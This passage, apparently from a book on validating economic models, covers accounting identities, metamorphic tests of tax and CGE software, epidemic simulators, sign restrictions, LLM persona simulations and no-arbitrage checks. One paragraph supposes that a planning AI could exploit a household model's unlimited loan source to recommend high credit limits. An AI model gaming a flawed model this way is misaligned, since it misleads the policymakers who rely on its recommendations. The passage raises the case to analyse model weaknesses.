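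Grasselli and Nguyen Huu (2026), in *From debt crises to financial crashes (and back)*, run such a check on a model with the same three sectors. They add up the financial balances of households, firms and banks and get zero. The sum would be zero for any investment rule, wage rule or interest rate, because each payment appears once as income and once as spending.

In their model, investment depends on profits, and households simply consume whatever output is left:

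consumption = output − investment.

Households therefore buy the remaining goods whether their wages have risen or fallen. Grasselli and Nguyen Huu call this a shortcoming and refer to another model in which consumption has its own rule. Neither a solver nor an inspector would detect the shortcoming from the accounts alone.

Accounts for whole sectors can also leave out transactions within a sector. Firms in the same model borrow to buy existing assets, such as property, from other firms. The buyer's loan creates an equal deposit for the seller, so the sector's loans and deposits both rise and its net worth stays the same. The purchase itself does not appear in the payments table, which only covers payments between sectors and between the firms' current and capital accounts. Yet this speculative borrowing is one of the main ways the model economy becomes unstable. Checking such transactions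 one by one would require accounts for individual firms.

### When official statistics do not balance

Real accounts contain measurement errors, so a correct model may not match them exactly. Statisticians can measure a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by adding up either what people spend on its output or the incomes that the output generates. The two totals should be equal, since every payment for a product ends up as somebody's income. In practice they differ, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the difference as the statistical discrepancy.

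The discrepancy is often one per cent of GDP or more, while the US economy usually grows by only two or three per cent a year. If the discrepancy changes by a percentage point within a year, the two measures give growth rates about a point apart, and a model that looks accurate against one may look poor against the other.

A small discrepancy does not prove that the statistics are accurate, either. Statisticians estimate the rent homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, and include it in both spending and income. If the estimate is too high, it inflates both totals and leaves the difference between them about the same.

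Sometimes a persistent residual leads to a discovery. When an investor in one country buys shares or bonds from another, the issuer's country should record a liability and the investor's country an asset. For the world as a whole, these assets and liabilities should be equal, but official statistics have long shown more liabilities than assets. Zucman (2013), in *The Missing Wealth of Nations*, traced much of the gap to tax havens.

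Suppose a French investor holds American shares through an account in Switzerland. The United States records a liability to a foreigner. Switzerland records nothing, because the shares belong to neither a Swiss bank nor a Swiss resident, and the French authorities may not know about the account. The statistics therefore include the liability but not the asset. Zucman estimated that households held about 8 per cent of the world's financial wealth in tax havens, and that about three quarters of this was missing from the records. Under plausible assumptions, including the missing wealth turned the euro area from a net debtor into a net creditor.

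Zucman could not tell from the gap alone who owned the wealth, so he also needed other evidence, such as the figures that the Swiss central bank publishes on foreign customers' holdings. A modeller who scaled up every country's recorded assets until world assets matched liabilities would have closed the gap but assigned much of the hidden wealth to the wrong countries.

### Whether the accounts help with forecasts

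The accounts of a whole country can show that a trend depends on growing debt. If we define a sector's balance as its income minus its spending, then

private balance + government balance + foreign balance = 0.

The foreign balance is what the rest of the world earns from the country minus what it spends there. Suppose a government has a surplus of 1 per cent of GDP and the rest of the world has a surplus of 4 per cent, because the country imports more than it exports. The country's households and firms together must then be spending more than they earn, by 5 per cent of GDP.

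Godley (1999), in *Seven Unsustainable Processes*, used this identity to warn about the United States. The government had moved into surplus while the country was importing far more than it exported, so growth relied on households and firms spending more than their income. He argued that their debts could not keep rising faster than their incomes. The private sector's deficit followed from the identity, but his conclusion that it had to end was a judgement about how borrowers and lenders behave. He identified a real danger but not when it would strike. The United States had a mild recession in 2001 and a severe one that began at the end of 2007.

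After the crisis, Bezemer (2009), in *"No One Saw This Coming"*, identified a dozen people, including Godley, who had publicly warned of it. He argued that many of them thought in terms of balance sheets and debt, which the standard forecasting models of the time largely left out. This is weak evidence for the accounting itself. Bezemer started with people who had been right, so his list does not show how many others used similar methods and predicted crises that never came. Some people on the list had also not used a stock-flow consistent model. Robert Shiller, for example, was mainly concerned that house prices had risen far above their historical level.

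Models that satisfy the same accounting identities can also make very different predictions about crises. Grasselli and Nguyen Huu's model builds on one by Steve Keen, another economist on Bezemer's list. In their version, a stock market crash reaches the rest of the economy because nervous banks charge higher interest on loans. Their simulations all satisfy the accounting identities, but the outcome depends on how strongly banks react. The economy may absorb the shock, or credit, output and profits may fall together and keep pushing each other down.

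Terry-Doyle and Barrett ran their model with two rates of productivity growth and two levels of debt that firms wanted. They simulated each combination 100 times, for the equivalent of 100 years after a warm-up period, and counted a crisis whenever real GDP growth fell below −3 per cent. The table shows the average probability of at least one crisis in a given year:

| | Firms want less debt | Firms want more debt |
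|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows by 2 per cent a year | 0.15% | 0.46% |
| Productivity does not grow | 0.74% | 0.66% |

The highest probability is about five times the lowest. More debt made crises more common when productivity grew. Without growth, the difference between 0.74 and 0.66 per cent is small compared with the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. The model is stock-flow consistent in all four cases, so its accounts give no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

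The accounts could not have helped Terry-Doyle and Barrett choose the model's parameters either. They estimated some from real data and chose others so that the growing economy avoided absurd outcomes, such as hyperinflation or a lasting unemployment rate above 50 per cent. The accounts would balance even under hyperinflation, because every payment would still have a payer and a recipient. The model's matrix also includes a central bank that the model does not describe in detail, which lends when a failed bank's depositors cannot cover its losses. Because this central bank can lend any amount, the books balance however large the losses are.

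The best evidence that such models can forecast comes from Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. Their model simulates the Austrian economy with millions of individual people and firms, and its structure is based on the country's national accounts. Its forecasts were competitive with those of two standard kinds of model when tested on data not used to fit the models. One of these was purely statistical, and the other assumed that households and firms plan ahead rationally.

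This shows that a model can keep detailed accounts without losing accuracy, but not that the accounts improve accuracy. The models compared also differed in their data and in their rules for how people form expectations. To measure what the accounts contribute, researchers would have to remove them from a model, keep everything else the same, and compare the forecasts.

### Twelve million household ledgers

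Some recent simulations use neural networks to make decisions and ordinary accounting to work out the consequences. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from the University of Hong Kong. The researchers constructed 500 million artificial household profiles from survey data and trained several networks to choose between financial options as survey respondents do. A separate ledger tracks each household's cash, spending and debt to the nearest hundredth of a yuan.

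The researchers checked a set of 10 million profiles for contradictions and found no one-person households with a child. But in 82,864 profiles, or 0.8 per cent, personal income was in a higher bracket than household income, which is impossible unless another member had a loss. The simulations use the household figure. Such checks can find contradictions between two recorded numbers, but not a plausible number that is wrong. For example, the researchers set missing annual household incomes to 72,000 yuan, and the ledger would balance with any other figure.

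In their largest experiment, 12 million households could each borrow to buy something for 20,000 yuan, or put off the purchase. The same households then faced the choice again with a price and a credit limit of 30,000 yuan. Both times, the ledger followed them for a year. Since income was the same in both cases, any extra spending had to come from debt or savings:

extra spending = extra debt at the end of the year + cash used up − extra interest.

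Interest is subtracted because it adds to a household's debt, or uses up its cash, without buying anything. On average, debt was 2,072.45 yuan higher, cash was 928.76 yuan lower, and interest was 114.03 yuan higher. Adding the first two amounts and subtracting the third gives 2,887.18 yuan, exactly the increase in spending that the simulation reported.

The households' accounts therefore balance, but the published accounts cover only households. The extra spending across 12 million households comes to about 35 billion yuan. Complete accounts would record this money as revenue for firms, and some of it would return to households as wages. Here household income is fixed, so the shops' extra sales create no jobs. The share of households that defaulted rose from 17.3 to 19.0 per cent, but there is no bank whose losses on the loans could limit further lending.

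This is reasonable for studying how households respond to a credit offer when nothing else changes, but it is not enough for predicting what would happen if a government raised credit limits for everyone. *Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026), a news report on an earlier version of the system, describes another experiment, in which the missed payments of 10,000 households affected the credit they were offered later. That is a step towards including the lender, but a bank also needs a balance sheet on which missed payments reduce its own funds. Terry-Doyle and Barrett's banks have one, and they lend less after losses. The Austrian model includes such accounts for millions of people and firms, so scale need not be an obstacle.

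Even complete accounts would not show whether the households behave realistically. Li and colleagues tested this with data on 1,060 Chinese households and a tax cut from 2018. They simulated the last four months of the year with and without the cut, which was worth an average of 221.1 yuan per household in that period. Each household could spend the money or keep it, so in this version, without interest, the changes in spending and cash must add up to 221.1:

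| Who decides | Change in spending | Change in cash | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully rational planner | +249.6 | −28.5 | 221.1 |
| YN-Lite-4B, a neural network | +502.8 | −281.7 | 221.1 |
| YN-master-9B, a larger network | −904.4 | +1,125.5 | 221.1 |
| YN-mini, a small network | −2,006.1 | +2,227.2 | 221.1 |

Every row satisfies the identity, but the predicted responses to a tax cut differ even on whether people spend more or less. The network YN-master-9B predicted that households would respond to a gain of 221 yuan by cutting their spending by 904, which is hard to believe. Yet it had the smallest average error in forecasting what each household spent that year. Its error was only 2 per cent lower than that of a forecast that repeated the household's earlier spending, and its average forecast was almost 20 per cent too low. For a government considering a tax cut, the response matters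 more than the forecast, and neither the accounting identity nor the forecast error revealed that the predicted response was implausible.

The researchers found another problem by translating the question. In a smaller set of purchase decisions, they raised the price and the credit limit by 50%. When YN-mini received the descriptions in English, average predicted spending rose by 17,148 yuan. When it received them in Chinese, with the same ledger and financial terms, the average rose by only 1,194 yuan. At least one of these predictions must be badly wrong, since a household's finances don't depend on the language used to describe them.

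A planning AI that used the 12-million-household model to find the policy that raised consumption most could exploit the missing accounts. It could recommend high credit limits, because the model's loans come from a source that never runs out. This resembles a metabolic model that grows faster by making energy from nothing. Adding a bank with limited funds would remove the unlimited source of loans, but the planner's results would then depend on how the modeller expects banks to react to losses, which is also a behavioural assumption.

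## Tests that change the input in a known way

Translating a question into another language should not change a household's predicted spending. To use a metamorphic test like this one, the tester must know beforehand how changing the input should affect the output. In economics and social science, that expectation can be anything from nearly certain to a guess.

### Multiplying every price

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model describes a whole economy, in which households choose what to buy, firms choose how to produce it, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Governments use these models to predict the effects of taxes and tariffs. In many of them, only relative prices matter. If an hour's work pays £10 and a loaf costs £2, it matters only that an hour's work buys five loaves. The equations therefore cannot determine the general level of prices, so the modeller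 sets one price, called the numeraire, and the model calculates the others relative to it.

Dixon and Rimmer (2010), in *Johansen's Contribution to CGE Modelling*, describe a test that uses this property. The tester raises the numeraire by 10 per cent and solves the model again. Every amount of money should rise by 10 per cent, and every real quantity, such as the number of loaves or hours of work, should not change.

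Consider an economy in which people work 40 hours in total and a loaf takes 0.2 hours to make. The government takes 20 per cent of earnings above an allowance of £100 and spends the money on bread. The wage is the numeraire, and the table shows what happens when the tester raises it from £10 to £11:

| | Wage of £10 | Wage of £11, allowance rises to £110 | Wage of £11, allowance stays at £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
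| Price of a loaf | £2.00 | £2.20 | £2.20 |
| Earnings | £400 | £440 | £440 |
| Tax | £60 | £66 | £68 |
| Loaves bought by households | 170 | 170 | 169.1 |
| Loaves bought by the government | 30 | 30 | 30.9 |

The model in the last column fails because households buy less bread. The economy still makes and sells 200 loaves in every case, so its accounts balance and an accounting test would have missed the problem. The programmer may have forgotten to link the allowance to prices. The test is good at finding mistakes like this, where someone has confused real quantities with sums of money.

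But the last column may also be right. If the law sets the allowance at £100 and nobody changes it, people pay a larger share of their income in tax when wages and prices rise together. Dixon and Rimmer limit the test to models without nominal rigidities, which are prices or payments that stay fixed in money terms. A mortgage with fixed repayments is another example, because it becomes easier to repay when wages and prices rise. A model that includes such contracts should fail the test unless the tester scales the contracts too. A model of people with money illusion should fail even then, because such people might work longer hours after a 10 per cent pay rise even though prices have risen just as much.

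A model can pass the price-scaling test even if its numbers are wrong. If a loaf really took 0.4 hours to make, the model would predict twice the true output and still pass. Dixon and Rimmer found a less obvious error in USAGE, their model of the United States economy. They made the model reproduce the changes in what Americans bought between 1992 and 1998, and used it to calculate how tastes must have changed. The first results implied that Americans had turned against nearly all food products. The likely cause was that the model had people spending too much of any extra income on food, so it could match the data only if tastes shifted away from food. When Dixon and Rimmer reduced this response to income, the problem disappeared. The price-scaling test could not have revealed the error, because it leaves real incomes unchanged.

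*Validation in Computable General Equilibrium Modeling* (Dixon and Rimmer, 2013) lists five things that users want to know about a model's results: whether the computation is sound, whether the data are accurate and current, whether the model captures the relevant behaviour and institutions, whether it is consistent with history, and whether it can forecast. The price-scaling test mainly helps check the computation.

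### Tests drawn from tax law

Written rules are another source of tests. The US tax code has more than 2,600 pages of statutes, so it can take an expert to work out what one person owes. It is often easier to say how the tax should differ between two people who are alike in all but one respect.

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, used such comparisons to test OpenTaxSolver, a free program that calculates US federal income tax. With the help of legal and tax experts, they wrote 16 relations for the 2020 tax year. Several concern the earned income tax credit, which reduces the tax of workers with low or moderate incomes. These are some of the relations:

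| Change to the tax return | Required effect on the refund |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer is blind, or is 65 or older | It does not fall |
| A married person who files separately claims the earned income credit | None, because they are not eligible |
| A couple with an income above $56,844 claims the earned income credit | None, because they are not eligible |
| A taxpayer claims medical expenses of up to 7.5 per cent of income | None, because only expenses above this level count |
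| A couple has more dependent children | It rises at least as much for a couple earning less than $400,000 as for one earning more |

The last relation compares four tax returns, because it concerns how the benefit of having children depends on income.

The researchers' program searched at random for tax returns that broke a relation, concentrating on those that broke it by the most. The versions of OpenTaxSolver for 2018 and 2019 passed every test, but the 2020 version broke seven of the 16 relations and the 2021 version broke six. In all 18,258 tests of couples above the income limit in 2020, claiming the credit changed the refund because the software had not checked whether their income was too high.

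Other faults were much rarer. In 33 of 18,096 tests of the 2020 version, a couple who claimed a larger education credit received a smaller refund. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues attribute this to rounding when the refund is close to zero. They treat 90 passes in a row as very strong evidence that a relation holds for at least 95 per cent of similar cases. A relation can meet that standard and still fail in rare cases. For example, 90 independent tests have only about a 15 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 33 cases in 18,096.

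A test must also change when the law does. In 2020, a married person who filed separately could not receive the earned income credit, but claiming it changed the refund in 16,381 of 19,936 tests of the software. For 2021, the law made such people eligible, so the researchers changed the relation from "the refund stays the same" to "the refund does not fall". The 2021 version passed all 32,343 tests, although nobody had corrected the program. A tester who kept the old relation would have reported the now-correct behaviour as a fault. The new relation is weaker, because a program that never paid these people the credit would satisfy it too.

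Another difficulty is deciding which taxpayers are alike. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) gives the example of two people who receive an annuity, a regular payment from an insurer or pension fund. If their annuities began at the same time, their tax returns should be similar. But if one began several years earlier, the law entitles that person to larger tax benefits, so a tester who ignored the start dates would be wrong to expect similar returns.

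### Errors that cancel in a comparison

Tax software can satisfy a correct relation and still calculate the wrong tax. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A single person pays 10 per cent on the first $11,600 of taxable income and 12 per cent on the next part, up to $47,150, so someone with $20,000 owes $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12 per cent to the whole income would calculate $2,400, but it would still pass a test that a higher income never leads to lower tax.

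The paper looks for such errors by comparing how fast the tax rises at different incomes. Raising income from $9,600 to $10,600 should add $100 to the tax, and raising it from $12,600 to $13,600 should add $120, but the faulty program adds $120 both times. The comparison has to cover both sides of the boundary between tax rates. One formula in the paper only limits how far the two rates may differ, so a flat tax would pass it.

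But a program that overcharges everyone by $500 would pass all 16 of the original relations and the new comparison, because the $500 cancels whenever the test subtracts or compares two results. Metamorphic tests therefore have a null space too, which here includes any constant error. Checking the program's result for a single taxpayer against the correct tax, worked out by hand, would reveal the error.

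Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues use language models to write both the tax software and the tests. On complex tasks, their system had a worst-case pass rate of 45 per cent, compared with 9 to 15 per cent for larger models used alone. Automation makes it easier to write many relations, but a language model that misinterprets the law could make the same mistake in both the program and the test, so the test would not catch it.

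These relations describe what people owe, which may differ from what they pay. If some taxpayers claim credits they aren't entitled to and the authorities don't notice, a correct forecast of tax revenue must account for the resulting refunds. An accurate world model used to plan a government's budget could therefore violate a relation that tax software must satisfy.

### Expected directions in an epidemic

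Experts can often predict the direction of a vaccine's effect on an epidemic, even though no exact law describes how the epidemic will respond. In the simple epidemic model, for example, faster transmission means more people eventually catch the disease. A simulator of this kind that predicts the opposite has an error.

The tester must specify which output should rise, and when. A more contagious disease can leave fewer people infected on a given day late in the epidemic, because a fast outbreak may be over when a slow one is at its peak. A test that required more people to be infected on every day would reject a correct model.

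Comparing two runs is also harder when a model's results vary by chance. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) discusses Covasim, a simulator that several countries used to inform their COVID-19 policies. Covasim simulates individual people, and its results vary between runs even with the same settings. A single run with a vaccine may, by chance, have more infections than a single run without one. The usual solution is to run both versions many times and compare the distributions. But a run can take hours, and Covasim has 64 input parameters, 27 of which contain further parameters.

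Covasim already had tests that ran 88 per cent of its code, but many of them relied on the user to judge whether the output was correct. Two of them, for example, ran the model with different vaccines and plotted the results for someone to inspect. Tests like these can reveal a crash, but a wrong result may go unnoticed unless the person inspecting it knows what it should look like.

Clark and colleagues propose to save time by using the results of earlier runs. The difficulty is that those runs may differ in more than the setting under test. Suppose modellers have saved 200 runs and mostly simulated the vaccine in towns where people have many contacts:

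| | Average infections with the vaccine | Average infections without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many contacts | 600 (80 runs) | 800 (20 runs) | −200 |
| Few contacts | 200 (20 runs) | 300 (80 runs) | −100 |
| All runs together | 520 | 400 | +120 |

The vaccine reduces infections in both kinds of town, but the overall averages seem to show that it causes 120 more. To correct this, the tester compares runs with the same level of contact and then averages the differences:

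effect = Σ_z P(z) × [average with vaccine at z − average without vaccine at z],

where z is the level of contact and P(z) is the share of runs at that level. Each level accounts for half the runs, so the effect is 0.5 × (−200) + 0.5 × (−100) = −150. The simulator passes the test.

To decide which variables need this correction, Clark and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An expert draws the graph, and its assumptions usually can't be tested. If the expert left out the level of contact, the tester would wrongly report a fault. Testers of simulators have an advantage over epidemiologists because, if all the settings of each run were saved, none of them can be a hidden cause, and the tester can settle a doubtful case with new runs.

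This test checks only the direction of the change, so the simulator would also pass if the vaccine prevented 15 infections instead of 150. The expected direction may also be wrong when people change their behaviour. Suppose a vaccine halves the chance of infection from each contact, but people feel so safe that they triple their contacts. Infections would then rise at first, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A simulator that correctly included this change in behaviour would fail the test, while one that kept contacts fixed would pass.

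### When feedback reverses an effect

Economic models contain many such feedbacks, and some are hard to anticipate. Dixon and Rimmer describe an example from the first CGE model, which Leif Johansen built in 1960 to represent the Norwegian economy as 22 industries. Johansen calculated how each of the model's 86 outputs responded to each of its 46 inputs and examined all 3,956 results. He used a much simpler model with a single industry to work out what to expect.

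The simple model suggested that a 1 per cent rise in total employment would raise each industry's output by between 0 and 1 per cent. The full model's results were in that range for every industry except the one that made equipment, whose output fell. Johansen's explanation seems to have gone wrong partway through, so Dixon and Rimmer completed it. Higher employment increases the demand for all consumer goods, including housing. Most industries can meet the extra demand by using more workers and less capital, but more housing requires more buildings. Total capital in the model is fixed, so buildings replace some of the equipment. There is then less equipment to maintain, so the industry that makes it sells less.

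The unexpected sign therefore followed from the model's assumptions, not from a programming error. But tracing the cause also exposes a weak assumption, that the economy's capital can change from equipment to buildings to suit the industries that use it. Dixon and Rimmer find this rather uncomfortable. Whether to trust the prediction depends on whether the assumption is acceptable for the question being studied.

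A rough calculation can sometimes predict the size of an effect as well as its sign. Suppose a tax of $20 per ton reduces carbon dioxide emissions from 6 to 5 billion tons a year. The first tons cost almost nothing to avoid and the last ones cost about $20 each, so the average cost is about $10 a ton, or about $10 billion a year in total. If a model gives a very different figure, Dixon and Rimmer advise against trusting it until someone can explain the difference.

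### Permitted patterns of signs

Feedback can make it impossible to predict the sign of any single effect. A model may nevertheless permit only certain combinations of signs. Suppose that consumption C rises with investment I, because building factories creates jobs, and that investment rises with consumption, because firms expand when sales are good:

C = aI + u

I = bC + v

Here a and b are positive numbers of unknown size, u measures the confidence of households and v the confidence of firms. Solving the two equations gives

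C = (u + av) / (1 − ab)

I = (bu + v) / (1 − ab).

If ab is less than 1, greater confidence of either kind raises both consumption and investment. If ab is more than 1, all four effects are negative. So we can't predict the sign of any one effect without knowing a and b, but all four must have the same sign. The model therefore permits only two of the 16 possible combinations of signs.

Suppose a researcher finds in the data that household confidence raises consumption but lowers investment. No positive values of a and b can produce this result, so the model is wrong. Perhaps it leaves out interest rates, which may rise when households borrow more, making investment more expensive.

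According to *Econometric Modeling and Model Falsification*, economists seldom used this kind of analysis because they had looked for individual signs that a model determines and rarely found any. Buck and Lady (2012), in *Structural sign patterns and reduced form restrictions*, show that one can always test the pattern of signs instead. Buck and Lady (2015), in *A New Approach to Model Verification, Falsification and Selection*, add that some models pass standard statistical tests even though they could not have generated the data. They also show that estimating a single equation can be enough to falsify a model. In the example, the equation for C alone requires u and v to have effects with the same sign.

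The test depends on estimates, which have errors. If household confidence has a small positive effect on investment, an estimate from a limited sample may still be negative. The researcher has to consider how certain each sign is before rejecting the model.

A model may pass every test of signs and still get the sizes of effects wrong. If a and b are both 0.5, a one-unit rise in u raises consumption by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 units. If both are 0.9, consumption rises by about 5.3 units. If the first figure is true but a planner uses the second, it will expect about four times the real benefit from a policy that raises household confidence.

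Sign tests are more useful when competing models predict different signs. In Wassily Leontief's earlier input-output model, extra demand for one industry's products never reduces another industry's output, because the first industry just buys more from its suppliers. In Johansen's model, workers and capital are limited, so an industry that expands usually draws them away from others. Most effects between industries are therefore negative, though some are positive, such as the effect of food production on agriculture. If extra demand for cars reduced furniture output in a real economy, this would count against Leontief's model but not Johansen's.

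### Language models that answer as people

Some researchers use language models to simulate people. They give the model a persona, a description of a person, and ask it to complete a survey or try out a product as that person would. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, and they call validation the central challenge in the title of the journal version. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that researchers should check whether their findings still hold when they change the simulation before drawing conclusions about society.

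One check is to reword a question or list its possible answers in a different order. Real people's answers depend on wording and order, so, as with money illusion, a faithful model's answers should shift by about as much as people's do. Suppose 54 per cent of real respondents choose an answer when it comes first, and 46 per cent when it comes last. A model that gives 50 per cent both times is too consistent, and one that gives 90 and 10 per cent is far too sensitive. The tester needs an experiment on people to measure the real shift. Other changes, such as giving the simulated respondents different serial numbers, should have no effect.

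*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the largest collections of personas, with 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive. Each record describes a person by up to 1,290 characteristics, and rules exclude contradictions, such as someone whose main language is English but who knows no English. The researchers released about a million records and adjusted them to approximate real statistics on age, region, gender and whether people live in towns. The other characteristics may not occur in realistic proportions or combinations.

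They then ran a kind of metamorphic test. For each of ten traits, such as politeness, long-windedness and the use of emoji, they gave five personas the trait and five its opposite. They tested each persona in surveys, conversations with chatbots, websites and apps, for a total of 400 trials. The simulated person behaved as the persona required in 366 of them (91.5 per cent).

This figure measures how well the language model follows a description. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how closely the result resembles a real person. For example, a model that put an emoji after every word would count as an emoji user, although hardly anyone writes like that. The same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the personas in the 400 trials and judged whether it had played them correctly, with no human judge.

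The failures clustered around certain traits. In the apps, none of the five personas described as impolite behaved impolitely. When the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the personas, the success rate fell to 79 per cent, and none of 20 trials produced a long-winded person. The researchers attribute such failures to the models' normal behaviour, which can override the persona. A company that used these personas to test its customer service might therefore test it on too few rude or rambling customers.

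Comparing different language models can expose errors even without data on real people. In another experiment, the researchers gave three models the same personas and asked them to choose a plan on a product page. The share that chose a paid plan ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 per cent across the models. At least one of these figures must be wrong by 35 percentage points or more, whatever share of real people would pay. Across 88 questions and measures, the typical agreement between two models about individual personas was no better than chance.

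The models agreed more closely when a trait was directly relevant to the task. In one experiment with a financial product, all three ranked the personas in the same order according to how trusting they were. This does not show that the order is right, because language models learn from much of the same text and may have learned the same stereotype.

Li and colleagues recommend treating such results as hypotheses to test on people, and suggest two ways to compare the simulations with records of real conversations. The first is to train a classifier to distinguish simulated users from real ones. If it does no better than chance, the simulated users resemble the real ones in the features it examines. The second is to derive a persona from the first half of a person's conversation and use it to predict what that person wrote next. To show that the persona helps, the prediction must be better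 than one made with someone else's persona or with none. The researchers would also need to exclude public conversations that the language model could remember from its training.

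## No-arbitrage, consistent choice and coherent forecasts

If gold is cheaper in London than in Zurich, traders can buy it in London and sell it in Zurich until the prices are equal. Arbitrage is a trade that makes a certain profit without any outlay, and economists often assume that prices do not allow it. This is a behavioural restriction, because it holds only if somebody notices the price gap and can act on it. Economists similarly assume that shoppers' choices do not contradict each other. Researchers can test any model of prices or purchases against these restrictions, but a violation does not prove the model wrong.

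### Prices that leave no free profit

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. Suppose a share costs £100 and pays no dividend, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and both options have a strike of £100 and a date one year away. Compare two packages:

- a call and a deposit of £95.24, which will grow to £100;
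- a share and a put.

If the share ends the year above £100, the owner of the call uses the deposit to buy one, and the owner of the put lets it lapse and keeps the share. If the share ends below £100, the first owner keeps the £100 and the second sells the share for £100. The packages are worth the same in every case, so they should cost the same today:

C + K/(1 + r) = P + S,

where C is the price of the call, P the price of the put, K the strike, r the interest rate and S the price of the share. This is put-call parity. If the call costs £10, the put must cost £5.24. Suppose a model predicts £7 instead. At that price, a trader could borrow a share and sell it together with a put for £107, buy the other package for £105.24 and keep £1.76. The package would cover everything the trader owed at the end of the year.

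Put-call parity holds however the share's price moves, so an inspector can apply it without a theory of the stock market. But it fixes only the difference between the two options' prices, which is £4.76 here. A model that predicts £20 for the call and £15.24 for the put also passes.

Further rules link calls with different strikes and dates. They are simplest when the interest rate is zero and the share pays no dividend:

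- a call never has a negative price;
- raising the strike by £1 lowers the price by no more than £1 and never raises it;
- the price at a middle strike is at most the average of the prices at two strikes equally far above and below it;
- a call with a later date costs at least as much as one with the same strike and an earlier date.

Suppose a model predicts prices of £14, £10 and £5 for calls with strikes of £90, £100 and £110. The average of the outer two prices is £9.50, so the middle price is too high. A trader could buy the two outer calls for £19 and sell two of the middle calls for £20. At expiry, this combination pays up to £10 if the share price is between £90 and £110, and nothing otherwise. The trader gains £1 now and can't lose anything later.

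Cohen, Reisinger and Wang (2020), in *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices*, turn such rules into an algorithm. Each rule is a linear inequality in at most three prices, so they can write all of them as Ac ≥ b, where c lists the prices. Any broken inequality reveals an arbitrage. To repair the prices, a linear programme finds the smallest changes ε that satisfy every rule:

minimise the sum of |ε|, subject to A(c + ε) ≥ b.

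In the example, the smallest change that makes the prices consistent is lowering the middle price from £10 to £9.50. The resulting prices may still be wrong. If the true prices were £15, £10 and £5, the repair would have changed a correct price and left the incorrect one in place.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to more than ten years of daily prices for currency options. Arbitrage was more common in emerging-market currencies than in major ones, and on most days the algorithm had to change few prices or none. Many of the violations in major currencies before mid-2012 came from overpriced one-day options. The researchers suspect that the data provider's cleaning method caused the overpricing, in which case a correct model of the market would not have matched the data.

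Many of the violations were also impossible to exploit. The researchers had mostly used the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices, but traders have to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one. A second version of the algorithm therefore keeps each repaired price between the two where possible. Where it isn't possible, a trader could have made a real profit. On the afternoon of 12 June 2020, such opportunities were rare in options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, until a few minutes before the stock market closed, then became much more common for about a quarter of an hour. A model that ruled them out would have been wrong for those minutes, but this hardly matters to most users.

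In simulations, Cohen and colleagues added noise to prices from a known model and then tried to recover its parameters. Their estimates varied less when they first repaired the prices to remove arbitrage. They also suggest repairing prices predicted by neural networks, which usually have no built-in protection against arbitrage.

### The failure of covered interest parity

Covered interest parity applies the same reasoning to currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen, a one-year dollar deposit pays 2 per cent and a yen deposit pays nothing. An investor can deposit a dollar and have $1.02 after a year. Or she can change the dollar into yen, deposit the yen, and sign a forward contract today that fixes the rate for changing them back. Neither choice exposes her to a change in the exchange rate, so both should pay the same:

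1 + r_US = (1 + r_JP) × S/F,

where r_US and r_JP are the two interest rates, S is today's exchange rate and F the forward rate, both in yen per dollar. Parity requires a forward rate of 98.04. If the actual rate is 97.56, the investment in yen pays 2.5 per cent in dollars, so a bank could borrow dollars at 2 per cent and gain half a percentage point with no currency risk.

Textbooks treat covered interest parity as central to international finance, and it held almost exactly in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, 2018) shows that it failed during the crisis and did not recover afterwards. Between 2010 and 2016, deviations from parity for major currencies averaged 0.24 percentage points a year for three-month contracts and 0.27 for five-year ones. At the end of 2015, the five-year deviation for the yen was about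 0.9 points, more than the difference between Japanese and American interest rates.

One possible explanation for the gaps was that the banks quoting yen rates were riskier than those quoting dollar rates. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with loans secured by collateral, and with bonds that a single German state-backed bank had issued in several currencies. Gaps remained for several currencies, and the trade still earned an average of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year after costs.

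The timing of the gaps points to bank regulation. Banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter, and a larger balance sheet means tighter limits. The gap for one-month contracts jumped exactly one month before the quarter ended, when a new contract would first appear in the report, and the gap for one-week contracts jumped one week before. The gap for three-month contracts, which always cover a quarter's end, showed no such jump. Traders could see the profit, but taking it used up room on a bank's balance sheet.

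The trade is also riskier in practice than in theory. *Risk and Specialization in Covered-Interest Arbitrage* (Moskowitz, Ross and colleagues, 2024) examined confidential records of banks' daily positions. The banks borrowed and lent for different lengths of time and bought risky assets to hedge their currency contracts, so they tended to trade only in markets they knew well.

A model that enforced parity after 2008 would have been wrong, and an inspector who used parity as a test would have rejected a correct model. Suppose a Japanese insurer bought five-year dollar bonds at the end of 2015 and removed the currency risk with contracts of the same length. At a gap of 0.9 percentage points, this would have cost about $9 million a year for every billion dollars invested, compared with a similar investment in yen. A model with parity built in would have predicted no such cost, so a planner using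 it would have had no reason to avoid the loss.

The years of near-perfect parity may have been the exception. In *Covered Interest Parity*, Accominotti, Cen and colleagues (2025) collected daily rates for 19 currencies between 1921 and 2025, with interruptions for war and capital controls. They found economically significant deviations from parity in every period except the mid-1990s to 2006, so a modeller who used data only from those years would have found strong evidence that parity holds.

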